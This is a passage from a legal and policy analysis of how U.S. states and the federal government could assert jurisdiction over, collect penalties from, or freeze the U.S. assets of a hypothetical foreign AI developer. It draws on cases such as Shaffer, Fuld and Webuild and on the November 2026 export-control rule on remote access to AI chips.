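*Fuld* removes the minimum-contacts requirement for federal claims in federal court. It does not change Marshall's premise in *Shaffer* that taking property is an act against its owner, because that premise does not depend on relations between states. A federal regulator that seized Farland's chips to satisfy an unrelated claim would still have to show that making Farland answer that claim was fair.

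The regulator could argue that the Fifth Amendment is now flexible enough for a court to consider unrelated property. Newsom considered a version of this argument in a footnote, because WPP had one of its two headquarters in New York and, after *Fuld*, a defendant's contacts might no longer need to relate to the claim. "Perhaps," he wrote, but he did not think *Fuld* gave him clear enough authority to adopt that rule, and the New York headquarters did not outweigh WPP's lack of notice.

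The regulator might do better if it sought only the $4 million balance instead of $10 million. Marshall thought the size of a claim was irrelevant to whether a state court could hear it, but a reasonableness test weighs the burden on the defendant, and Farland has less to lose from the smaller claim. This is a reason to reconsider Silberman's suggestion of a lower threshold for claims limited to property. However, Farland would face much the same defense costs either way, and would have had about as little warning.

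Footnote 37 of *Shaffer*, which concerns plaintiffs who have no other court in which to sue, also has a counterpart here, because the plaintiff's interest in relief is one of the three factors. That interest did not save the heirs' case in *Rodriguez*, although they had no other court. At least one older rule about property also survives under the Fifth Amendment, if the Ninth Circuit is right in *Nasri* that a court must have some control over the property it forfeits.

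The U.S. Supreme Court may soon say more, since by November 2026 litigants had asked it to take four cases whose issues included personal and in rem jurisdiction. Unless the Court clarifies *Fuld*, lower courts will have to keep deciding case by case how much an unrelated asset counts toward jurisdiction.

### A clause that Congress could write

Congress does not have to wait for them. Suppose it required large developers to publish safety frameworks and added this clause:

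> A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue consents to personal jurisdiction in federal court if, more than 90 days after this Act takes effect, it knowingly trains or runs a frontier model on computing hardware in the United States. The consent covers only civil actions by the federal government concerning the safety framework for that model.

The clause satisfies Roberts's requirement of conduct related to the United States, because training a model in an American data centre is conduct on American soil. The claim would also concern that same model, which makes the clause narrower than the 2019 terrorism statute, under which an office in the United States could expose the PLO to a suit over an attack in Israel. The word "knowingly" protects a developer whose cloud provider moved a job to an American server without telling the developer.

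The foreign-policy reason is harder to apply to foreign AI developers. Congress had spent decades restricting the PLO's activities in the United States, and Roberts treated the 2019 statute as part of that policy. A duty to publish a document looks more like ordinary business regulation. Still, Congress could cite its export controls on AI chips and the danger of foreign models being used in attacks, and courts would probably give such findings considerable weight. *Legislative Control of Personal Jurisdiction*, the Transnational Litigation Blog post, suggests more broadly that Congress's wish to apply its law to foreigners itself creates an interest in jurisdiction to which the Court will defer, but concedes that this "may be bootstrapping."

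The clause narrowly limits which claims can be brought and who may bring them, but it covers a whole class of companies. Roberts stressed that the terrorism statute did not reach "just any run-of-the-mill private defendant." The revenue threshold and the definition of a frontier model would limit the clause to a small number of developers. Congress could match *Fuld* more closely by naming Farland, but that would encourage it to single out unpopular foreign companies, a concern that *Further Thoughts* already raises.

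The 90 days give Farland notice and time to move its work elsewhere. A company with that much revenue could also afford American lawyers, so a court would probably find the suit reasonable. If Farland's home country passed a law like the British one, forbidding its companies to defend such cases, Farland could argue that the burden had become severe. Congress should not let that argument succeed automatically, or any country could exempt its developers from American courts by passing such a law.

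The clause would also need two accompanying provisions. One should specify how to serve a developer abroad, since courts will not infer that authority. Gligorov could not rely on the racketeering statute's service provision because he had not met its conditions. The other should specify whether the duty covers a model trained partly abroad, to overcome the presumption against applying federal law there.

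All this might change little for a model that Farland trained in a data center in the United States. A claim about that training would probably pass even the minimum-contacts test, with contacts counted nationwide as in the MiniMax case, so the clause would mainly make the result more certain.

Congress could go further and drop the link to training, relying on property alone. Any developer with assets worth more than $1 million in the United States would then be answerable for all its models everywhere. Farland's chips would be enough even if they were used only for payroll. The best precedent for this is the premises provision that the Court upheld in *Fuld*, which requires no link between the premises and the attack. But Roberts described that provision as a rule about what two particular organisations could do in the country, and he was "wary" of approving weaker connections. Holding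 money in an app store's account is a weaker connection because it is barely conduct. Thomas and Gorsuch would presumably uphold the broad version, but the other justices have given no sign that they would.

Congress has little reason to take the risk. It could instead tie jurisdiction to offering a model to American users. That rule would reach developers that own nothing in the country and would be much more clearly connected to public safety. Property would then matter mainly after judgment, when the government could try to collect the penalty from Farland's American assets.

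## Can a judgment won elsewhere be collected from assets in the state?

*Shaffer* limits a state's power to collect a debt much less than its power to decide whether the debt is owed. In footnote 36, Justice Marshall wrote that "there would seem to be no unfairness" in letting a creditor who has won in a court with jurisdiction collect wherever the debtor has property, even in a state that could not have tried the claim. The debtor has already had a chance to defend itself in the first court.

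The footnote is tentatively worded, and it was not part of what the Court decided because Heitner was not a creditor of that kind. Later courts may therefore decline to follow it, and an Italian construction company recently asked the Third Circuit to disregard it.

### A hospital in Santiago

In 2014 Chile's Ministry of Public Works awarded a contract for a new hospital in Santiago. The contract passed to a Chilean company, Sociedad Concesionaria Metropolitana de Salud (SCMS), which hired the Chilean branch of Astaldi, an Italian builder. Astaldi began restructuring its debts in Italy in 2018. SCMS concluded that Astaldi could not finish on time, ended the contract in January 2019 and won an arbitration in Chile. A Chilean court reduced the damages but otherwise upheld the award, which is worth more than $140 million.

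During the arbitration, most of Astaldi's business went to Webuild, another Italian construction company. Webuild owns a Delaware company called Webuild US Holdings, and SCMS asked the federal court in Delaware to enforce the award against Webuild's shares in it. The shares had no connection with the hospital. Like Heitner, SCMS was relying on shares in a Delaware company, but in its case arbitrators had already decided that Astaldi owed the money.

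The District of Delaware dismissed the case in September 2024. SCMS had argued that a company creates minimum contacts by choosing to place property in a state, an argument Farland's state might also make about the 500 chips. The court said the argument "cannot be squared with Shaffer." It added that footnote 36 would not help SCMS either, because SCMS had not identified any court finding that Webuild, rather than Astaldi, was its debtor.

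On May 18, 2026, the Third Circuit set aside the dismissal in *Sociedad Concesionaria Metropolitana de Salud S.A. v. Webuild S.p.A*. Judge Fisher (2026) distinguished suits that establish a liability from suits that collect one. When a creditor wins, the original claim merges into the judgment, and the creditor gets a new, narrower claim based on the judgment. Minimum contacts must relate to the dispute, but in a collection suit the dispute is over, so Fisher saw no reason to require that link.

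Webuild relied on *Rush v. Savchuk*, where the insurer's promise could not support jurisdiction over the driver. Fisher replied that Savchuk had not yet established that Rush was liable. He also quoted a warning in *Mallory* against reading *Shaffer* to mean that *International Shoe* had discarded every older method of obtaining jurisdiction. He thought that if Webuild were right, debtors could deliberately keep their assets in places where no court had jurisdiction over them.

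Marshall was discussing judgments from other American states, which the Full Faith and Credit Clause makes enforceable. That clause does not cover foreign judgments or arbitration awards. Fisher nevertheless applied the footnote to awards under the New York Convention, a treaty on enforcing foreign arbitration awards, and approved of decisions applying it to foreign judgments. Either way, the debtor can still object that the original court or tribunal had no power over it.

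### Is Webuild the debtor?

Fisher's distinction works well for a debtor that took part in the original case, but Webuild was not a party to the arbitration. SCMS says Webuild took over Astaldi's obligations along with its business, and Webuild denies it. Fisher told the trial court to settle the question, with a full trial if necessary, because a court can always decide facts on which its own jurisdiction depends. If the trial court finds that Webuild is Astaldi's successor, a competent court will have found that Webuild is the debtor, as footnote 36 requires.

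This is close to circular. The footnote doesn't require contacts because a proper court has already decided who owes the money, yet Webuild would have to litigate that question in Delaware because it owns unrelated shares there. It is also a substantial question, on which the two sides had filed more than 150 pages of briefs and expert declarations, and the answer may depend on Italian law. On the other hand, if creditors could pursue only the company named in the award, a debtor could avoid paying by moving its business into a new company. Fisher's solution at least spares Webuild a second trial about the hospital.

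Webuild asked the Third Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling "deepens a circuit split," according to Mealey's *Jurisdictional Ruling In $140M Award Row 'Deepens' Circuit Split, 3rd Circuit Told* (2026). The court refused to wait for Webuild's planned petition to the U.S. Supreme Court and sent the case back to Delaware on July 20, 2026, as Mealey's *3rd Circuit Issues Mandate After Denying Stay Pending Contractor's Petition For Cert* (2026) reports. In Connecticut, however, a federal judge dismissed SCMS's petition on the same award in January 2026 for lack of jurisdiction and said the matter belonged in Italy, according to Law360's *Sociedad Concesionaria Metropolitana De Salud S.A. v. Webuild S.P.A*.

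### What other appeals courts require

Fisher relied on three Ninth Circuit decisions and one from the Second Circuit, and conceded that they discuss the footnote "without much explanation." In the oldest, *Glencore Grain Rotterdam B.V. v. Shivnath Rai Harnarain Co.* (2002), Glencore tried to enforce a British arbitration award against an Indian company in California. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged "considerable authority" for collecting from unrelated property. But Glencore lost because it had not identified any specific property in California, as *Justices' Ruling Will Ease Foreign Arbitral Award Enforcement* (Cinotti, 2025) explains.

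In *Office Depot*, the domain-name case, the creditor already had a judgment, and the Ninth Circuit thought that judgment satisfied due process if the debtor received proper notice. In *Cerner Middle East Ltd. v. iCapital, LLC* (2019), the same court required that a competent court have given judgment against the defendant and that the defendant own property in the state. Taken literally, the first condition would have been a problem for SCMS, whose award named Astaldi.

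The Second Circuit's *Frontera Resources Azerbaijan Corp. v. State Oil Co. of Azerbaijan Republic* (2009) offers less support. It held that a court needs jurisdiction over either the debtor or its property before enforcing a foreign award. That implies property can be enough, but the main question was whether the court needed jurisdiction at all.

Courts in New York and Texas have recognised foreign judgments against debtors with no property in the state, in case some turned up later. Fisher called such decisions "constitutionally suspect" to the extent that they require no jurisdiction at all. In a case against SpiceJet, an Indian airline, the Washington Supreme Court held that the debtor must have property in the state if the court has no other basis for jurisdiction. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Jurisdictional Puzzles about the Enforcement of Judgments & Arbitral Awards* pairs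 this decision with *Webuild*. Both decisions require property in the state, but it need not be related to the dispute.

A regulator therefore has to find an asset before it can collect. Farland's chips are easy to identify, but a developer that rents all its compute may own no comparable asset.

### The first court still needs jurisdiction

Footnote 36 applies only after a court with proper jurisdiction has decided the case, so it does not help a state whose only basis for jurisdiction is the defendant's property. Suppose the state attached Farland's cloud balance, Farland did not appear, and the court entered a default judgment for the full $10 million. If the state took that judgment to Ohio, where Farland had other property, Farland could argue that the original court had no jurisdiction over it. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *World-Wide Volkswagen Corp. v. Woodson* (1980) that a judgment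 entered in violation of due process is void in the state that issued it and is not entitled to full faith and credit elsewhere.

Farland still takes a risk by not appearing in the original court. If the Ohio court found that the original court did have jurisdiction, perhaps because Farland had sold its model to residents there, Farland could no longer argue that it had complied with the law. Farland could instead appear in the original court to dispute jurisdiction, but if it lost, it would be bound by the ruling under *Baldwin v. Iowa State Traveling Men's Association* (1931) and could not raise the issue again in Ohio.

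The state should therefore prove jurisdiction even if nobody appears to oppose it. A file with subscriber records and training logs would be much more useful in Ohio than a judgment that mentions only a bank balance.

### Will a state collect another state's fine?

A valid judgment can be unenforceable in another state if it imposes a penalty. The leading case is *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892). Collis Huntington had lent money to a New York company. One of its directors, Attrill, had signed a certificate falsely stating that shareholders had paid in all its capital, and New York law made a director who did so liable for the company's debts. Huntington won a judgment of about $100,000 in New York and tried to collect it in Maryland, but the courts there refused to enforce it because they considered the New York law penal.

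The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Justice Horace Gray asked whether the purpose of the law was "to punish an offence against the public justice of the State" or to give an injured person a private remedy. Huntington was recovering his own loan, so Maryland had to honour the judgment. The Privy Council in London also ruled for him the following year, in a parallel case from Ontario.

An AI penalty looks penal under Gray's test. The attorney general brings the case, the state keeps the money, and the amount depends on the violation, not on anyone's loss. An earlier decision, *Wisconsin v. Pelican Insurance Co.* (1888), closely resembles Farland's case. Wisconsin had won a judgment in its own courts against a Louisiana insurer that failed to file returns with Wisconsin's insurance commissioner. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to enforce it, because the rule against enforcing another government's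 penal laws also covered money penalties and judgments for them.

The Court later narrowed the rule. *Milwaukee County v. M. E. White Co.* (1935) required courts elsewhere to honour a state's tax judgments but left open whether they must also honour judgments for penalties. *Nelson v. George* (1970) concerned a prisoner in California who also faced a sentence in North Carolina. The Court said there that the Full Faith and Credit Clause does not require states to enforce one another's penal judgments. Nevada's highest court applied that exception in 2011 and declined to enforce a California judgment that the city of Oakland had won against a billboard company.

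States remain free to collect each other's penalties. Many already have reciprocal arrangements for taxes, and legislatures that pass similar AI laws could add one for AI penalties. The three existing AI laws include no such arrangement.

Fines from other countries are also hard to collect. By the count Fisher cites, thirty-nine American jurisdictions have adopted some version of a uniform act on foreign money judgments, but the act excludes fines and other penalties. Farland's home country therefore generally could not use the act to take the chips as payment for a fine under its own AI law.

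The name a court gives a payment does not determine whether it counts as a penalty. In *de Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2016), the Ninth Circuit considered a French order that an American art editor pay €2 million for continuing to infringe the copyright in photographs of Picasso's works. French courts use such payments to make people obey orders, which sounds penal, but the money was for the rights holder and the Ninth Circuit did not treat it as a fine. A state could seek refunds for Farland's subscribers instead of a penalty. Other courts would be more likely to enforce that judgment, but the state would struggle to show how much a missing safety framework had cost each subscriber.

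A federal AI regulator would avoid most of this trouble, because a creditor can register one federal court's money judgment in another district and collect on it as if the second court had issued it.

### Missouri's $24 billion

Missouri has won one of the largest judgments ever entered against another country and has little prospect of collecting it. In April 2020 it sued China, the Chinese Communist Party and seven other bodies over the pandemic. A federal appeals court let only one claim proceed, that the defendants had hoarded masks and other protective equipment. None of them appeared in court, and the default judgment in *Missouri v PRC* (2025) awarded the state $24,488,825,457. The judge added $8.04 billion in lost tax revenue, including projected losses up to 2051, to about $123 million in extra spending on equipment, and tripled the total under antitrust law. Hollingsworth (2025),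 in *Missouri is trying to collect on a $25 billion court judgment*, gives the interest rate as 3.91 percent, which adds almost $1 billion a year.

The Transnational Litigation Blog's *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri’s COVID Suit* says Missouri is highly unlikely to "ever see a penny of it." The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act gives a government's property even stronger protection from seizure than it gives the government from suit. Missouri can seize the Chinese state's property only if China used it commercially in the United States and used it for the hoarding of protective equipment at issue in the case. Property of the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the Chinese Academy of Sciences is easier to reach. If they do business in the United States, Missouri can seize their American property whatever they use it for. But Missouri served both of them by email, and the blog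 argues that neither an international treaty nor Chinese law allowed this.

In November 2025, Missouri asked the State Department to formally deliver the judgment to China. The Missouri Attorney General's Office said it would then return to court for the certification it needs before seizing any assets. Hubei, the province that includes Wuhan, hired an American law firm in August 2026 to overturn the judgment, and Missouri answered that the challenge came too late, according to the Epoch Times' *湖北聘美律所挑战疫情赔偿判决 密苏里州回应* (2026).

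Reuters' *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (2026) reports that a Wuhan court has accepted a suit against Missouri by the city's government and the two scientific institutions, which are reportedly seeking about $53 billion. Legal experts interviewed for Hancock's *China’s lawsuit makes Missouri’s $25 billion COVID judgment even harder to collect* (2025) said the countersuit could expose American assets to retaliation.

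Farland is a private company, so sovereign immunity would not protect it. A creditor with an enforceable judgment could take its chips regardless of how they were used. If Farland's home government owned most of the company, the Act would apply, but it protects the property of state-owned businesses less than the state's own.

Another of Missouri's difficulties would also arise in collecting from a private company. Missouri cannot seize the property of Smithfield Foods, a pork producer owned by a private Chinese conglomerate, because Smithfield was not a defendant and having a Chinese owner does not make it liable for China's debts. If a sister company of Farland's owned the 500 chips, a state with a judgment against Farland would have to sue the sister company too, or show that it was liable for Farland's debts, as SCMS is trying to do with Webuild.

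### Freezing the chips while the suit runs elsewhere

A judgment may come too late if the debtor has already moved its property. *Shaffer* left room for a state to hold property as security while a creditor sues in a court with proper jurisdiction, and a federal court in San Francisco considered such a case within months. In *Carolina Power & Light Co. v. Uranex* (1977), an American utility said that Uranex, a French uranium supplier, had refused to deliver at the agreed price. The companies were to arbitrate in New York, but Uranex's only known American asset was about $85 million that a San Francisco mining company owed it under another contract.

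The utility had attached that debt, and Uranex invoked *Shaffer*. The court let the attachment stand while the utility pursued its claim in New York. It asked whether the property was in California only by chance, and whether California was a reasonable place for Uranex to contest the attachment. The California court would not decide who had broken the uranium contract. Without the attachment, Uranex could have collected its $85 million and left the utility with an award it could not enforce in the United States.

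Farland's chips satisfy both parts of that test, since Farland chose the hall and could contest the freeze there without much hardship. But the court also needs legal authority to order the freeze. In *Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal judges could not use an ordinary injunction to stop a debtor from disposing of unrelated assets before judgment in a suit for money. The creditor has to use an attachment statute, and many of these are written for cases where the main suit is in the same state.

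The owner also has a right to be heard. In *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991), a man had attached another's house as security for an assault claim, without a hearing or any showing of emergency. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this violated due process. To freeze Farland's chips without warning, a state would need evidence that Farland was about to ship them out. It would also need to show that the eventual judgment would be enforceable where the chips were, because a court has no good reason to hold property for a fine it will refuse to collect.

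### New York wins, Nevada has the chips

Suppose Farland has assets in Nevada and sells its model to New Yorkers. Farland publishes no framework, and New York's attorney general sues under the RAISE Act after the law takes effect. Farland's steady sales in New York give the court there jurisdiction. The court finds four violations and imposes the maximum penalty for each, $10 million in total.

Footnote 36 removes the constitutional objection to collecting in Nevada, even though the chips there never ran the model that New Yorkers use. At $30,000 each, 334 chips would cover the judgment. If a forced sale brought only half that price, as it might, all 500 would raise $7.5 million. Farland would still owe $2.5 million, which New York could try to collect from the app-store money.

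But Nevada's courts would probably refuse to enforce the judgment, as they did with Oakland's against the billboard company. New York would then have a valid judgment against a solvent company with chips in Nevada, but it could not collect from those chips unless Nevada's legislature changed the rule. Nevada's attorney general could act only if Farland had broken a Nevada AI law.

New York might do better in its own courts, since the rule against enforcing other governments' penalties does not stop a state from collecting its own. In *Koehler v. Bank of Bermuda* (2009), New York's highest court held that a judge with jurisdiction over someone holding a debtor's property can order that person to hand it over, even if the property is outside the state. The app store is based in Nevada, but it sells Farland's subscriptions to New Yorkers. If that gives a New York court jurisdiction over the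 store, the court could order the store to pay New York the $6 million it owes Farland. Epstein collected Harris's debt to Balk in much the same way in 1896, except that New York would have proved its claim against Farland first.

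## Can a government act through the cloud provider or chip seller instead?

Before a court can order the app store to pay over Farland's $6 million, some court has to decide that Farland owes a penalty. A legislature can avoid that step by giving the store, the cloud provider or the chip seller a duty of its own. Suppose Congress forbade American cloud providers to rent large amounts of compute to any developer without a published safety framework. If Farland had no such framework and its provider rented it that much compute anyway, the provider would be breaking the law, and the government could sue the provider at its headquarters, where it is subject to general jurisdiction. Farland would lose a supplier, but no judgment would bind it.

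*Shaffer* does not prevent such a law, because it limits the power of courts to bind absent defendants and dispose of their property. The U.S. Supreme Court has usually treated losses caused by the regulation of someone else differently. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), officials had cut off a nursing home's public funding, and residents who would have to move wanted a hearing first. The Court held that they had no right to one, because the government had acted against the home and affected them only indirectly. It had taken a similar view of contracts in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923). The government had requisitioned a mill's entire output of steel plate during the First World War, and the Court held that a customer whose purchase contract became worthless as a result had no right to compensation.

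Farland's lawyers would quote Marshall's warning in *Shaffer* that a state may not assert indirectly a power it may not assert directly. The warning has some force against an order that names Farland and punishes it for an old violation, because the provider would be helping impose a penalty that no court had approved. It has much less force against a rule that applies to all customers. The $4 million balance is a separate issue. If the law only ends the service, Farland and the provider can settle the refund under their contract. If the law makes the provider withhold the money, the government has interfered with Farland's property, and Farland can demand a fair procedure.

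Congress used this method against TikTok, the video app then controlled by the Chinese company ByteDance. A 2024 statute barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing or maintaining the app in the United States until ByteDance gave up control, with penalties of up to $5,000 per American user. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law against a free speech challenge in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). Jurisdiction was not in dispute. An AI law that cut Americans off from a model would probably face the same free speech objection. Apple and Google removed the app when the ban took effect, and TikTok went offline for several hours. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement. Large American companies will obey such a law quickly, but only while they believe the government will enforce it.

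### Four jobs for a cloud provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim, Tim Fist, Janet Egan and colleagues, was the fullest early proposal for governments to regulate AI through cloud providers. It gave providers four roles. As securers, they would protect AI systems and model weights from theft. As record keepers, they would log how much compute each customer used and make that information available to governments. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and activities. As enforcers, they would restrict or end service to customers who broke the rules.

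The proposal suits large training runs because they are hard to hide from the company that owns the machines. A developer would need about 32,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, to reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. A provider could see an order of that size in its billing records without reading any of the customer's data. It could also check whether Farland had posted a safety framework, but could not easily tell whether Farland had carried out the tests the framework described.

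In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers of rented computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The identification requirement was based on a 2021 executive order, and the reporting requirement on a 2023 order. The department had not finished the rule when President Joe Biden left office in January 2025, and his successor revoked the 2023 order on his first day in office.

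A January 2026 rule brought back customer checks as a condition of some chip sales (Federal Register, 2026). Exporters can seek licences for some chips bound for China if the company receiving them screens its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. The American government has no direct contract with that company and may have no practical way to sue it, but the company has a reason to comply because it wants the chips and the seller needs a licence to export them.

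### What the November 2026 rule forbids

Until recently, a Chinese developer that could not buy advanced American chips could often rent them abroad. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American authorities are also investigating whether the company diverted chips to China, which is a separate and older offence.

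The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, addressed rentals in an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, before the public had commented on it. The bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. According to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

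The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips when the person doing so knows that they are going to a data centre that will supply a "significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The requirement applies even if the data centre is in a friendly country, but the text does not ban renting computing power as such.

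The bureau will decide applications case by case. Sellers and data centres must investigate who their customers are and who owns those customers, so a Chinese developer cannot escape the rule by renting through a Singapore subsidiary. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

A data centre can also need a licence long after it bought its chips. If it starts selling large amounts of compute to covered companies, the bureau treats that as a new event requiring permission. Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions."

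The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees an unusual risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller files reports. The bureau also warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter limits on chips.

Because of these threats, the rule can work on a data centre in Malaysia that has no American office. Collecting a fine from its owner would raise the same problem of personal jurisdiction as collecting one from Farland. But the bureau can deny it more chips without first winning a lawsuit, and a data centre that cannot replace or expand its hardware will soon lose customers.

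### How much compute is significant?

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 15,800, and about 760 H100s would reach the threshold. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, so 334 would be enough.

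If Farland's 500 chips were H100s, their combined score would be 7.9 million, which is under the limit. The same number of B200s would score 18 million.

A developer might try to stay under the threshold at each site by spreading its work over many small data centres. The 32,000-chip training run would need at least 43. But the rule adds together "linked data centers," which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Computers that train one model together must exchange data continually, so the sites would probably count as linked. Splitting is more likely to work for running a finished model, because separate copies can answer users' questions without communicating with each other.

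### Would the rule touch Farland?

The rule's first condition is Farland's nationality. If Farland and its parent are both headquartered in countries that are not under an arms embargo, the rule does not limit how much compute Farland can rent, whether or not it has published a safety framework.

Suppose instead that Farland is based in Shanghai. The rule could then cut off its rentals in Malaysia without affecting its account with the provider in the American state. The text refers to data centres "wherever located," but the licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. An American provider that buys a chip and installs it in Ohio does none of these. The bureau's summary also refers to "overseas data centers."

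The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) would close that gap by letting the Commerce Department control a foreign person's use of an American-controlled item over a network "from a location other than where the item is physically located." Such items include everything in the United States, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), so the bill would cover a server in Ohio. It would apply to foreign persons of any nationality if the secretary of commerce decides that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The department would still have to write rules specifying which uses need a licence.

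The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 to 22. An earlier version had passed in 2024 and stalled in the Senate. The Senate's companion bill is narrower. According to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy research organisation IAPS, the Senate bill covers only people and organisations connected with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and only rented infrastructure. It would not cover a developer that trained a model on a managed platform, where the provider runs more of the software, so IAPS wants the Senate to add such platforms.

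| Measure | Developers covered | Compute in the United States | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-identification rule | All foreign customers of American infrastructure providers | Covered | Proposed January 2024; unfinished in January 2025 |
| November 2026 rule | Those based in embargoed countries or Macau, or with a parent there | Apparently not covered | In force since November 19, 2026 |
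| Remote Access Security Act, House version | Any foreign person, after a finding of serious risk | Covered | Passed the House January 12, 2026 |
| Senate version | Those connected with four named countries | Covered | Introduced December 2025; in committee in March 2026 |

In mid-November, ABC News still described the bill as having passed the House. The bill will lapse if it has not passed both chambers by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends.

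### Did the bureau need a new law?

Supporters of the bill had argued that the bureau needed it to control cloud rentals. Senator Dave McCormick, who sponsored the Senate version, said the bureau "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model on American chips remotely. The bureau issued its rule ten months after the House vote, although the bill had not become law.

The bureau's earlier opinions supported McCormick. In 2009 it advised that a company providing computing capacity is not the exporter of what its customers produce with that capacity. In 2014 it said that letting people use software in the cloud is not an export if they cannot download it. These opinions answered specific questions from individual companies, but the cloud industry relied on them as it grew.

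The bureau had begun to limit its exemption for cloud services before November. According to Baker McKenzie, the bureau warned in 2025 that giving access to advanced chips for training AI models could require a licence if the models might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and other listed countries. The new rule drops the need to show such a use. The law firm Wiley's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the old exemption without wholly reversing it.

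The bureau calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls," which is a fair description for new shipments. Export law has long restricted goods according to what the buyer will do with them, and here the goods are chips that cross a border. The bureau's position is weaker when a Malaysian data centre bought its chips legally years ago and now signs up a Chinese customer, because only data moves. The bureau then has to argue that taking on the customer changes the chips' use enough to count as a transfer, which looks much more like regulating the rental itself. The rule also makes assertions about whether earlier rentals to such companies were lawful, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable."

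A data centre that wanted to challenge the rule would have trouble getting a court to consider these arguments. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the bureau from most of the usual rulemaking procedures, and *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the department relied on the Act to skip advance notice and comment. The Act also excludes ordinary judicial review. A challenger would have to show that the bureau acted entirely outside its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that it misread the statute.

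Many companies will therefore comply without testing the law. IAPS describes a letter in which the secretary of commerce told Anthropic, an American developer, that it needed a licence to export two of its own models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter referred to sending or taking a model out of the country, and it was unclear whether that included use over the internet. Anthropic shut off access anyway. A cloud provider that received a similar letter about Farland would probably also interpret it cautiously, since losing one customer would harm it less than a dispute with the agency that licenses its business.

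### Freezing assets without a lawsuit

The president has a more direct power over Farland's property. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad, and then block, or freeze, property in which a foreign national has an interest. Farland would still own its chips, but nobody could move, sell or use them without the Treasury's permission. The cloud provider would have to hold the $4 million and the app store the $6 million, and Americans would generally have to stop doing business with the company.

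No court has to decide beforehand that Farland owes anything, so the president does not need the personal jurisdiction that a state court needs. But freezing property does not collect a penalty, and the Act allows the government to confiscate frozen property only in limited circumstances, such as an armed attack on the United States. A freeze is usually meant to put pressure on the owner or the owner's government. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court described frozen Iranian assets as a "bargaining chip" and let the president cancel the attachments that private creditors had obtained.

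That decision could keep the state from collecting. If the Treasury froze Farland's assets, the state would normally need a federal licence to collect from them, even with a valid judgment. The president could also release all the assets to Farland as part of an agreement with its home country.

A missing safety framework would be a poor reason to declare an emergency. The president would have a stronger reason if someone had used Farland's model to attack American hospitals and Farland had helped. Farland might still object that the Act does not let the president regulate the exchange of information and informational materials. In 2020 two federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok partly for that reason. This exception would protect the model's answers, or weights that Farland had published, more than it would protect the 500 chips.

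### What can a foreign owner demand?

Ralls Corporation, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon in 2012. The sites were in or near restricted airspace that the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop work, and President Barack Obama then ordered it to sell the projects. Neither the committee nor the president showed Ralls the evidence behind the orders.

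In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government violated due process by taking away property Ralls had acquired under state law without first telling the company what it planned to do, showing it the unclassified evidence and letting it reply. The court did not require the government to reveal classified material, and it did not question the president's judgment about the Navy's security, which the statute shields from review. The parties later settled.

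Unlike Ralls, Farland is not an American company. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), the same court held that a foreign organisation's office in Washington and interest in a small bank account entitled it to notice and a chance to respond before the government designated it a terrorist organisation. An earlier decision had said that a foreign group with no property or presence in the country has no constitutional rights. Farland has no office in the United States, but it has chips and money there, so it has a good argument for at least the procedure that Ralls received.

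The chips may thus be too weak a connection to let a state court decide the penalty claim, but strong enough to entitle Farland to a hearing. This is because the state wants to use the chips to settle a dispute about something else, while the Treasury wants to control the chips themselves, and an owner has an obvious interest in responding to an attempt to control its property.

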